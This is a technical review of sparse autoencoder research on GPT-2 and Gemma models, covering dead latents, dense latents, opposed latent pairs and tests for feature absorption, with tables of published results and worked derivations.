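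Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. Dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, although both used an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than the training window required for them to count as alive. The researchers suggest that training had settled into a poor solution that small adjustments couldn't improve.

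The standard auxiliary loss caused some of the dead latents in the Matryoshka SAEs. It trains every dead latent on the error left by the full dictionary, but latents in the inner portions also have to help reduce the much larger error that those portions leave on their own. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each portion its own auxiliary loss, fewer latents died and the SAEs recovered the features better, though some dead latents remained.

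L1 SAEs did not have this problem as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. Neither did matching pursuit SAEs, which activate latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.

The benchmark has four times as many features as these SAEs have latents, so a shortage of features can't explain the dead latents. Dead latents are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has more latents than there are features, which is how the 2022 Conjecture report suggested using them.

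### Rates for GPT-2 and Gemma

Published rates for these two model families are scarce, and they come mostly from SAEs that researchers trained for experiments.

| Dictionary | Layer | Width | L0 | Share dead | Definition or sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, no remedies | 8 | About 2 million | 32 | Up to 90% | Silent for 10 million tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, with AuxK | 8 | Various | Various | "Almost all" eliminated; no exact rate | Silent for 10 million tokens |
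| OpenAI's released GPT-2 suite | All | 32,768 and 131,072 | Fixed by k | No rate by layer or width in the accompanying paper | None given for the suite |
| Simon and colleagues, GPT-2 | 6 | 8,192 | 64 | None with suitable settings | Silent on 100,000 held-out examples |
| Gemma Scope | All | About 16,000 to 1 million | Several | No rate in the report | Firing frequencies over 20 million tokens, for one layer |
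| Gemma Scope 2 | All | About 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | No rate in the technical paper | Firing frequencies over 51 million tokens |

The 90% and the zero in the GPT-2 rows don't conflict. The dictionary with 90% dead latents is about 250 times as wide as the one with none, and it allows half as many active latents. The zero is also more impressive because it was measured with a stricter definition, under which every latent had to fire within only 100,000 examples.

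For Gemma, both of Google's reports plot how often latents fire but don't state how many never fire. Lieberum and colleagues plot six widths at layer 20 of the 9B model, all with an L0 of about 50, using 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. McDougall and colleagues use 50,000 passages of the same length and cover several model sizes and depths. These samples are large enough for a reasonable count, so reporting one would have taken little extra work.

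Outsiders can count dead latents themselves. Neuronpedia publishes firing frequencies for Gemma Scope latents, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses them in its analysis. The loading code on Google's model card for Gemma Scope 2 returns an object called "sparsity" along with each SAE. If that object contains a firing frequency for every latent, the zeros are easy to count, but the count means little without the number of tokens used to measure the frequencies. The safest course is to run the SAEs on a new sample of known size.

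The same applies to Bloom's GPT-2 suite, although a high count there could come from the faulty revival code rather than from GPT-2.

### A law of SAEs or a fault in training

The best evidence on this question comes from Simon and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs with the same width, k and range of learning rates on language, image, protein and genome models. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. For every language model they tested, including GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT, they found settings that left no latents dead. For many of the protein and image models, even the best settings left most latents dead until the researchers centred the activations.

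Changing only the source of the activations, or only the starting bias, reduced the share of dead latents to zero, so sparse training doesn't inevitably produce them. Most of the dead latents in this comparison therefore result from a training fault that researchers can diagnose and fix. The synthetic benchmark supports this, since latents died there even though plenty of features were left to find.

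This result is limited evidence about public dictionaries, because the SAEs had only 8,192 latents, half as many as the narrowest in Gemma Scope, and a comfortable L0 of 64. Gao and colleagues report that a larger proportion of latents die as dictionaries grow, and they cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Good remedies reduce the problem in very wide SAEs but don't remove it, since 7% of latents were dead in their own SAE with 16 million. That SAE hadn't finished converging, however, so longer training might have lowered the figure. A dictionary must also run out of features to represent at some width, but nobody knows what that width is for GPT-2 or Gemma.

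Gemma is also missing from the outlier study, but its SAEs may have the same problem. Lieberum and colleagues started the biases of the Gemma Scope SAEs at zero, without the centring that prevents death from outliers. They rescaled the activations to a standard size, but this multiplies the mean and the variation by the same number, so γ doesn't change. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope, can also be affected. On one image model, Simon and colleagues found that centring reduced the share of dead latents in a JumpReLU SAE from 63% to zero. Whether outliers kill latents in Gemma Scope depends on γ in each layer, which a researcher can calculate from a sample of activations without training an SAE.

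By the grades set out earlier, dead latents in GPT-2 are confirmed only in SAEs trained for a study. Gao and colleagues provide some support there for the prediction that dead latents become more common as width increases, but the clearest evidence that they become less common as L0 increases comes from synthetic data. Gemma Scope's SAEs, which come in six widths, could test both predictions if the sample is large enough to distinguish rare latents from dead ones in the widest dictionary.

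## Counting dense latents and deciding whether they are errors

Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on nearly half. They look like errors because an SAE is supposed to represent each token with a few specific latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. A latent that fires on a third of tokens, in recipes and court rulings alike, can't be very specific, and it is often hard to tell what it means from the passages where it fires.

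### Measuring density

To measure a latent's density, a researcher runs the SAE over a sample of text and divides the number of tokens on which the latent fires by the total number of tokens. This takes far less text than counting dead latents. With 10,000 independent tokens, the estimate for a latent that fires on 10% of them is accurate to about 0.6 percentage points.

Whether weak firings are counted matters more. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 latent that marks the first token of a passage but fires on about 30% of tokens. Their passages are 64 tokens long, so first tokens are only 1.6% of the text, and about 95% of the latent's firings must be on other tokens. Those firings are much weaker and have no obvious pattern, so the latent would be sparse if only strong firings were counted.

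Toy models give little guidance on how many dense latents to expect. Their features are usually absent from most samples and have a positive strength when present. A dense latent can still be correct in a toy model, since the four-feature example from Chanin and colleagues includes a feature that fires on 25% of samples. But these toy models contain nothing like position in a passage, which has a value on every token. We therefore can't use them to predict how an SAE will represent such a property, or how many such properties a language model has.

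### Rates in GPT-2 and Gemma

The fullest study of dense latents is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues. It plots the share of dense latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues give rates only for individual latents at layer 8.

| Model | Layers | Dense latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | The densest recurring latents fire on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens |
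| Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 4 | The share above 10% jumps in some layers, but the share above 20% does not |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 to 23 | The share is stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 and 25 | The share rises |

Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 imply that roughly 105 to 120 of its 16,384 latents, or about 0.7%, are dense. Each of these fires on more than 10% of tokens, so an average token activates more than ten of them.

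The rate of dense latents also depends on how the SAE is trained and on its L0. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) finds that, at the same L0 of 32, SAEs trained using the language model's gradients have more latents that are active more than 10% of the time than other designs do, but fewer moderately frequent ones. Setting L0 far too high also produces many dense latents, as Gao and colleagues saw in GPT-2 at k = 512.

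### Opposed pairs in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in layer 8 SAEs that differed in width and other training choices, and repeatedly found the same few. The densest, which fires on about 40% of tokens, fires increasingly strongly towards the end of a passage. The next, at about 35%, is strongest near the beginning, excluding the first token. Both would probably fire more often if the TopK rule didn't cut off their lower values. The third is the first-token latent. Another, at about 20%, is strongest on repetitive text such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation.

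The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity close to −1 with theirs. The opposite fired less often and had no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these pairs are a symptom of failed optimisation, in which the denser latent fires where it shouldn't and its opposite cancels the error.

Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports that most dense latents have an opposite that never fires at the same time. We would expect this if their encoder weights are also opposite. If one latent's raw value is p + b₁, the other's is −p + b₂, and both can be positive only if b₁ + b₂ is above zero. This finding is evidence against cancellation as a general explanation, but cancellation could still explain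 the GPT-2 latents. Counting how often the two latents in each pair fire together would test this.

### Removing the dense directions from Gemma

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations themselves. Their experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B had four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on 1 billion tokens and identify its dense latents.
2. Find the subspace that these latents span, which contains every direction that combinations of them can produce, and delete that part of each activation.
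3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. As a control, delete the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and train another SAE.

With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. Longer training didn't remove the dense latents either. In each run, their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

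If SAE training produced dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have appeared after the deletion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something in Gemma's activations causes them, but it doesn't show that the cause is a set of dense features. Deleting the subspace would also remove the dense latents if it held many sparse features that the SAE combines into a few dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they can't tell which ones.

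One weakness of the control is that it matches the number of deleted latents but not the amount of variation they carry, and latents that fire often are likely to carry more. An SAE might use dense latents simply to rebuild the directions in which activations vary most. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier workshop abstract, linked dense latents to the principal directions of variance. The later study found that this holds for only one opposed pair, which follows the direction of greatest variance. The other dense latents lie mostly outside even the top five directions, so variance alone is unlikely to explain them.

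### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mainly before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
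| Context-binding | When steering along an opposed pair changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change is in the expected direction more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than a fifth of the encoder's weight lies in the ten directions that least affect next-token scores | Late layers; 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | Dense only in the final layer, where they make up 20% of dense latents |
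| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing, with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One opposed pair, across layers |

The context-binding latents are the strangest, because their meaning seems to change from one text to another. An opposed pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the activations towards one latent or the other and had a second language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the best-performing pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic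 is current, or it could represent something general that nobody has named.

There is evidence that Gemma uses the directions of some nullspace latents. These directions hardly affect the scores that Gemma's last step computes for every possible next token. They can still affect the prediction indirectly, because Gemma rescales the whole activation to a standard size before computing the scores. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks all the others, which makes the prediction less confident.

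To test this, Sun and colleagues set the activation's component along a latent's direction to a constant and measured the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For one opposed pair, entropy fell, and it changed much more than for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the rescaling, as expected under this mechanism. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

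This experiment altered a direction regardless of which of its two latents was firing. The position test similarly used the activation's component along the decoder direction, even on tokens where the latent was inactive. Both results support the claim that the direction is meaningful in the model, but neither shows that the autoencoder should represent it with two latents. The six classes also cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

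### Why one direction gets two latents

To measure how common opposed pairs are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is a latent's encoder weights and d is its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found that only opposite pairs scored close to 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in another Gemma Scope layer and in TopK SAEs that the researchers trained on GPT-2 and Gemma.

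Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that such pairs can be the best solution to the SAE's training problem. Suppose a model stores a token's position in a 64-token passage as a number from 1 to 64 along one direction. Latent activations can't be negative, so a single latent has to measure position from one end, and its average activation is 31.5. Two opposed latents can instead measure distance from the middle, one for late positions and one for early ones. Their combined activation averages 16, which roughly halves the L1 penalty.

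In general, when the penalty is small, the best starting point is the variable's median. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents, neither of which fires on more than half of tokens. This fits the observed range of 10% to 50%. It may also explain the late-position and early-position latents in GPT-2, although Gao and colleagues don't say whether the two are opposites.

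On this account, describing one property with two latents is the optimal solution when latents can't be negative, rather than a failure of the optimiser. Dorrell derives this result for the L1 penalty with an ideal encoder, so it doesn't directly cover the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. But in *AbsTopK* (2026), Zhu, Khalili and Zhu also criticise the ban on negative values in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and propose keeping the k values that are largest in absolute size. According to Dorrell, the opposed pairs disappear in SAEs of this kind.

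The two latents could also represent two separate features that the model stores in opposite directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* contains toy examples in which two planted features share an axis like this. Such sharing works badly for common features. If two features fire independently on 30% of tokens each, only 57% of their variance is recovered, according to the formula from Shi and colleagues. A dense pair of separate features is therefore plausible mainly if the two rarely occur together.

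Opposite directions do not guarantee opposite meanings either. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines 30 nearly opposite pairs of latents from Gated SAEs, another design whose latents cannot take negative values. Judges found the two latents unrelated in 63% of pairs, about the same rate as for random pairs. Driving the two latents in opposite directions did not have opposite effects on the model's output, whereas using both signs of a single latent did. The study picked pairs by their geometry rather than how often they fire, so dense pairs might behave differently.

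Even the directions of individual dense latents may be arbitrary. The 2025 workshop abstract reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. A likely reason, given by Sun and colleagues, is that dense latents are active together so often that a mixture of the true directions can reconstruct the activations just as well. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on data with planted features that share a small subspace recover the subspace, but the individual latents change with the seed. Most of the unstable latents the paper finds in language models are rarely active, however, so it supports the mechanism but not its application to dense latents.

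### Training dense latents away

If a small change to the loss can remove dense latents cheaply, the activations don't require them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried this in 2025. They point out that the usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens costs as much as ten that fire on 5%. Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate f:

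penalty ∝ Σ (f + f²/f₀)

With f₀ at 10%, the single dense latent costs 3.0 and the ten sparser ones cost 0.75 together.

In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. The average automatic interpretability score tended to improve with the penalty when latents were weighted by how often they fired, but the unweighted average showed no clear pattern.

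Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress, because the penalty might just split each dense latent into several sparser ones that are equally hard to interpret. A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their write-up that covers this experiment. If dense latents are the axes of a dense subspace, splitting them could move the SAE further from the model's features while raising its interpretability score. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible.

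Their result is compatible with the deletion experiment. Gemma's activations contain a dense signal, and the loss determines how many latents the SAE uses for it and how often each one fires. The number of dense latents therefore isn't enough to show that a dictionary is faulty or that it has found the right features. For most dense latents, the evidence is still of the third grade, because researchers have observed a symptom but haven't isolated its cause. The position and entropy directions are the most likely to be features of the model, but the split of each one between two latents probably comes from the SAE.

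## Testing for feature absorption

We can test for absorption using a latent that detects a word's first letter, because we know which words it should fire on. Most dense latents are harder to judge because nobody knows what they should respond to.

### What the toy model predicts

The prediction comes from the toy model in which feature 1 fires only when feature 0 does. Merging the two directions into one latent cuts the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ whenever both features fire. The pair's average penalty over all samples falls from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ.

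The merged latent already supplies feature 0, so the general latent has to stay silent when feature 1 is present. Otherwise the SAE would add feature 0 twice. Chanin and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained SAE:

| Latent | When the encoder makes it fire | What the decoder writes |
|---|---|---|
| General | Feature 0 is present without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| Specific | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 + feature 1 |

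The general latent has the right decoder direction but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. Comparing only decoder directions with the planted ones would therefore miss the general latent's fault. The specific latent fires at the right times, but its decoder direction also includes the general feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They describe a range of solutions with a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

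- The general latent reads d₀ − δd₁ and writes d₀.
- The specific latent reads d₁ and writes d₁ + δd₀.

When feature 0 fires alone, the general latent has a strength of 1 and the specific latent is silent, so the reconstruction is correct. When both features fire, the general latent has a strength of 1 − δ and the specific latent a strength of 1. Their sum is

(1 − δ)d₀ + (d₁ + δd₀) = d₀ + d₁

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. The two strengths sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises, and full absorption has the lowest penalty in the range.

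In this proof the specific latent's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, which lets the total strength of the latents fall from 2 to 1. Most SAEs rule this out by fixing the length at one. The specific latent then needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), and the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls steadily as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds.

The proof depends on the hierarchy. If feature 1 ever fired without feature 0, the specific latent would wrongly add δ of feature 0, for a squared error of δ². The proof also compares only the solutions in this range. It doesn't show that training will end up at δ = 1, although it did in the toy model.

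Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. A TopK SAE can activate only a fixed number of latents on each input, so when one latent represents two features, another is free to reduce the remaining reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, trained on 12 features.

### Partial absorption

Features in a language model probably vary in strength, and one feature may often, but not always, accompany another. Chanin and colleagues tried both variations in the toy model.

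| Toy data | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 5% of feature 1's firings occur without feature 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 5% of feature 1's firings occur without feature 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

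In the first three rows, the specific latent writes the two features in a fixed proportion, contributing about 0.78 of feature 0. The general latent supplies the rest, so it fires at 0.22 when feature 0 has a strength of 1 and doesn't fire when that strength drops to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and a test that counts only latents that don't fire at all will miss it.

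Because absorption makes the encoder and decoder differ, one possible remedy is to force them to share weights. This worked in the toy model. But according to *Broken Latents*, SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to have absorption or something similar. Sharing weights also failed in toy models where the SAE had fewer latents than there were features, which may well be the case for SAEs trained on Gemma.

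### The first-letter test

The test on Gemma uses single tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. For each letter, it has five steps:

1. Train a probe to detect words that start with the letter.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. Train k-sparse probes with k = 1, 2 and so on, and keep adding latents while each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of the letter's words that are detected.
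3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues use integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than removing the latents one at a time.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose removal does most damage has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

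The result is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

If the probe correctly detects 1,000 words, of which the main latents miss 150, and 40 of those misses pass the last step, the rate is 4%. The other 110 misses have some other cause, or one that the test can't detect.

Step 2 keeps harmless splits, such as the separate latents for capital and lowercase L, out of the count, because both become main latents.

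Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They report that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work well. The cosine threshold is very low because it only screens out latents unrelated to the letter. The ablation provides the evidence that a latent has taken over.

The rate weights every word in the vocabulary equally, however often it appears in text. An SAE is more likely to have a latent for a common word than for a rare one, so the share of running text affected by absorption could be higher than the rate.

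### The word "short"

The earlier "short" example, which motivated this test, comes from the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. Latent 1085 fires in its place on "short" and also responds to "SHORT" and similar tokens.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 changed the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well below 0.5. In the control, removing the probe direction from latent 1085 before ablation eliminated this effect.

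In the toy model, the specific latent had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with feature 0, because the two features were equally strong. If latent 1085 is the sum of a "short" direction and a letter direction at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.12 with the letter direction means that the "short" part is about eight times as large as the letter part. Such a small letter part makes absorption easy to overlook when comparing directions. It doesn't reduce the incentive for absorption, because Gemma Scope's penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their strength. Silencing the letter latent lowers that number by one, however little the latent would have contributed.

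Absorption also makes it harder to change a model's behaviour by editing its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong first letter by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and switching on another letter's latent. The edits changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. They worked better in autoencoders with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. We would expect this if word latents carry some of the letter information, although a poorly chosen letter latent could also make an edit fail.

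### Replacing ablation with projection

To score the later layers, where the ablation test doesn't work, Karvonen and colleagues measure how much each latent writes along the probe direction. For latent i with strength zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the contribution along a probe direction p is

zᵢ(dᵢ · p)

Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from other latents that write along the probe in the positive direction. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M falls short of the activation's own component along p, the word's score is

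A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

This version detects partial absorption because it counts cases where the main latents still fire. It also detects absorption shared among several latents. Karvonen and colleagues made these changes after inspecting individual cases by hand. In some SAEs, most of the absorption they found was partial, shared or both.

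The score depends heavily on its settings. The 40% minimum contribution mentioned earlier is one possible setting, but Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum to zero for the results in their 2025 paper. They also allowed latents with any cosine similarity to the probe and put no limit on how many could count. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) distinguishes an absorption fraction score, which includes partial cases, from a full absorption score, which counts only cases where other latents have taken over completely. Two papers can therefore report quite different "absorption scores" for the same dictionary.

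### How absorption changes with width and L0

Both versions of the test support the toy model's predictions. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in autoencoders with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more at low L0. They saw no clear trend across layers, and absorption rates varied widely between letters.

They present their rates as plots. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026) gives numbers for the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. The absorption rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, with an average of 3.2%. Dvořák's curve has the same shape as Karvonen and colleagues' curve for JumpReLU SAEs but is about a third as high. Dvořák attributes the gap to Gemma Scope's better training.

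| Study | Model and layers | SAEs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 17 | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents | Ablation | More absorption in wider and sparser SAEs |
| Chanin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, first eight layers | Trained for the study: L1 for both models, TopK for Llama | Ablation | Absorption present |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 12 | Trained for the study: seven designs, about 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Projection | More absorption in wider SAEs, though only slightly for Matryoshka; less at high L0 |
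| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers each | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 to 1 million latents | Projection | More absorption in wider SAEs |

The Llama and Qwen results are evidence that absorption isn't limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and colleagues trained each of these SAEs on 500 million tokens. L0 ranged from 25 to 50 for Qwen and from 27 to 110 for Llama. The SAEs explained between 74% and 89% of the variance, so they weren't failing at basic reconstruction.

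The trend with width could partly reflect undertraining. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same number of tokens, and wider SAEs need more to converge. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because absorption also occurs in toy-model SAEs trained long enough to recover every independent feature. But nobody has compared absorption across SAEs of several widths that were all trained to convergence.

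In the Gemma Scope SAEs, letter latents at low L0 tend to be precise but miss many words that start with their letter. Raising L0 reduces absorption and lets them catch more of these words, but they also fire on many that start with other letters. Their average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE's letter latents matched the probes at any L0. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by changing the design, but this also makes them mix correlated features.

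### Counting too little and too much

The ablation test misses partial and shared absorption, and its results also depend on how well the model can do the task. If Gemma can't name a word's first letter, removing the latent that carries the letter won't change the answer much, so the test won't count the word. Dvořák made the spelling task harder or easier by changing the examples in the prompt. As accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection score stayed at about 60%. (The projection score is much higher because it covers a smaller group of words.) Researchers therefore can't safely compare ablation rates between a model that spells well and one that spells badly.

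The projection score can overestimate absorption. It sets no minimum contribution, so any latent whose decoder direction points even slightly towards the probe adds to A. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the probe. The main latents supply 8, a word latent supplies 1 and twenty unrelated latents supply 0.05 each. The score is 2/10, or 20%, although only half of that comes from the word latent. The score leaves out unrelated latents that point away from the probe, so they don't cancel these contributions.

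Both tests can also go wrong at the first step if the dictionary has no general latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies a probe-based version of the test to ReLU and TopK SAEs of three widths. On average, absorption again increased with width and sparsity. But in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the words they missed. These SAEs didn't represent the letter. Treating every missed word as absorbed would give them a very high absorption rate even though they had no real absorption.

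That finding is hard to reconcile with the Qwen SAEs trained by Chanin and colleagues, which also had a ReLU and an L0 between 25 and 50 but did show absorption. The two studies choose the main latents differently and may have trained their SAEs differently. Also, an L0 that is very low for one model and layer may be adequate for another.

### Properties other than spelling

The toy model predicts absorption wherever one property implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of pigs, which are mammals, and India, which is in Asia. A latent for mammals might therefore fail to activate on "pig". If absorption is this widespread, a latent for deception could have similar gaps, which would matter much more than a few misclassified words. However, nearly all the evidence comes from tests involving first letters.

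Dvořák tested several other properties that can be read directly from a token. Absorption of last letters followed much the same curve as absorption of first letters, and was more common at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not specific to first letters, but identifying last letters is still a spelling task.

The two methods gave different results on the more demanding test, which was whether a word is capitalised. Dvořák's projection test found a single dominant latent in place of the main ones on 12% of the 130 tokens examined (95% interval 7.7% to 19.1%), compared with 3% (1.4% to 8.1%) when a random direction replaced the probe. The intervals barely overlap. The ablation test found no absorption in any of the 727 candidate tokens from Gemma 2 2B or the 273 from Gemma 2 9B.

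The zero doesn't seem to come from a broken test or a model that can't do the task. Gemma 2 9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation test found first-letter absorption at a rate of 4.5% at the same layer and L0. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder until accuracy fell to about 90%, the test still found absorption at rates of 1.7% to 3.5%.

Dvořák concludes that the projection test appears to over-report absorption for features that are spread over several latents, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Dvořák's version of the test requires one latent to clearly dominate the others. The published score from Karvonen and colleagues adds up contributions from any number of latents, so the comparison doesn't test that score directly. Second, the ablation test also requires a single dominant latent. If several latents share the information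 about capitals, it would return zero even if together they had absorbed the general feature.

The result does show that a substitute latent like the one for "short" is rare or absent for capitalisation in these dictionaries. That counts against a simple reading of the toy model, which would predict such latents because every latent for a capitalised name implies capitalisation, just as "short" implies the first letter S. A general feature may need a clear latent of its own before a specific one can absorb it. Capitalisation was the only property outside spelling with enough tokens for a meaningful result. Dvořák had only 9 to 33 tokens each for words in full capitals and common suffixes.

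### Searching without labels

Probes can only test for properties that someone has thought to label. *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes an attempt to detect absorption in Gemma Scope without them. If a "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", it never fires on the same token as the "starts with S" latent, but both write the letter direction. Ablating either one should therefore affect some of the same latents in a later layer's SAE. The method searches for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects when ablated.

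The method didn't work. The similarity scores didn't separate into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption had both high and low scores. Some of the pairs it found were unrelated. Others did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had already used about a million prompts. A third kind consisted of latents for different single tokens, which can't fire on the same token but naturally have similar effects. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would be an example. The method also fails in theory if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature, because the two latents would then affect different latents in that SAE.

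Another way to find general and specific latents is to look for pairs in which one fires whenever the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also finds unrelated pairs. One latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A dense latent that fires on 20% of tokens appeared to be the general latent for many unrelated ones. A more basic problem is that this search misses absorbed pairs, because an absorbed general latent doesn't fire when the specific one does.

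Cao and colleagues suggest also requiring both decoder directions to point towards the specific concept. They estimate the concept's direction with a probe trained to predict when the specific latent fires, so they don't need human labels. This requirement helps remove unrelated pairs, but it can't recover a pair that the first condition excluded.

### GPT-2 and the claim about every SAE

Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The number is large because Gemma Scope has many SAEs for each layer. All the published SAEs in their study come from one model, one design, one site (the residual stream) and two widths, and all the tests use the same 26 letters. The rates are averages over letters, so a positive rate means only that the SAE absorbed some words for at least one letter, not that every general latent has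 gaps.

Later work has mostly extended the tests to new dictionaries rather than new properties. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* scores SAEs for MLP outputs as well as the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, apply the projection test to published SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and to others for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-70M. They want to measure how removing some of a model's weights affects existing SAEs, so they use absorption as a standard measure of quality and don't investigate its cause.

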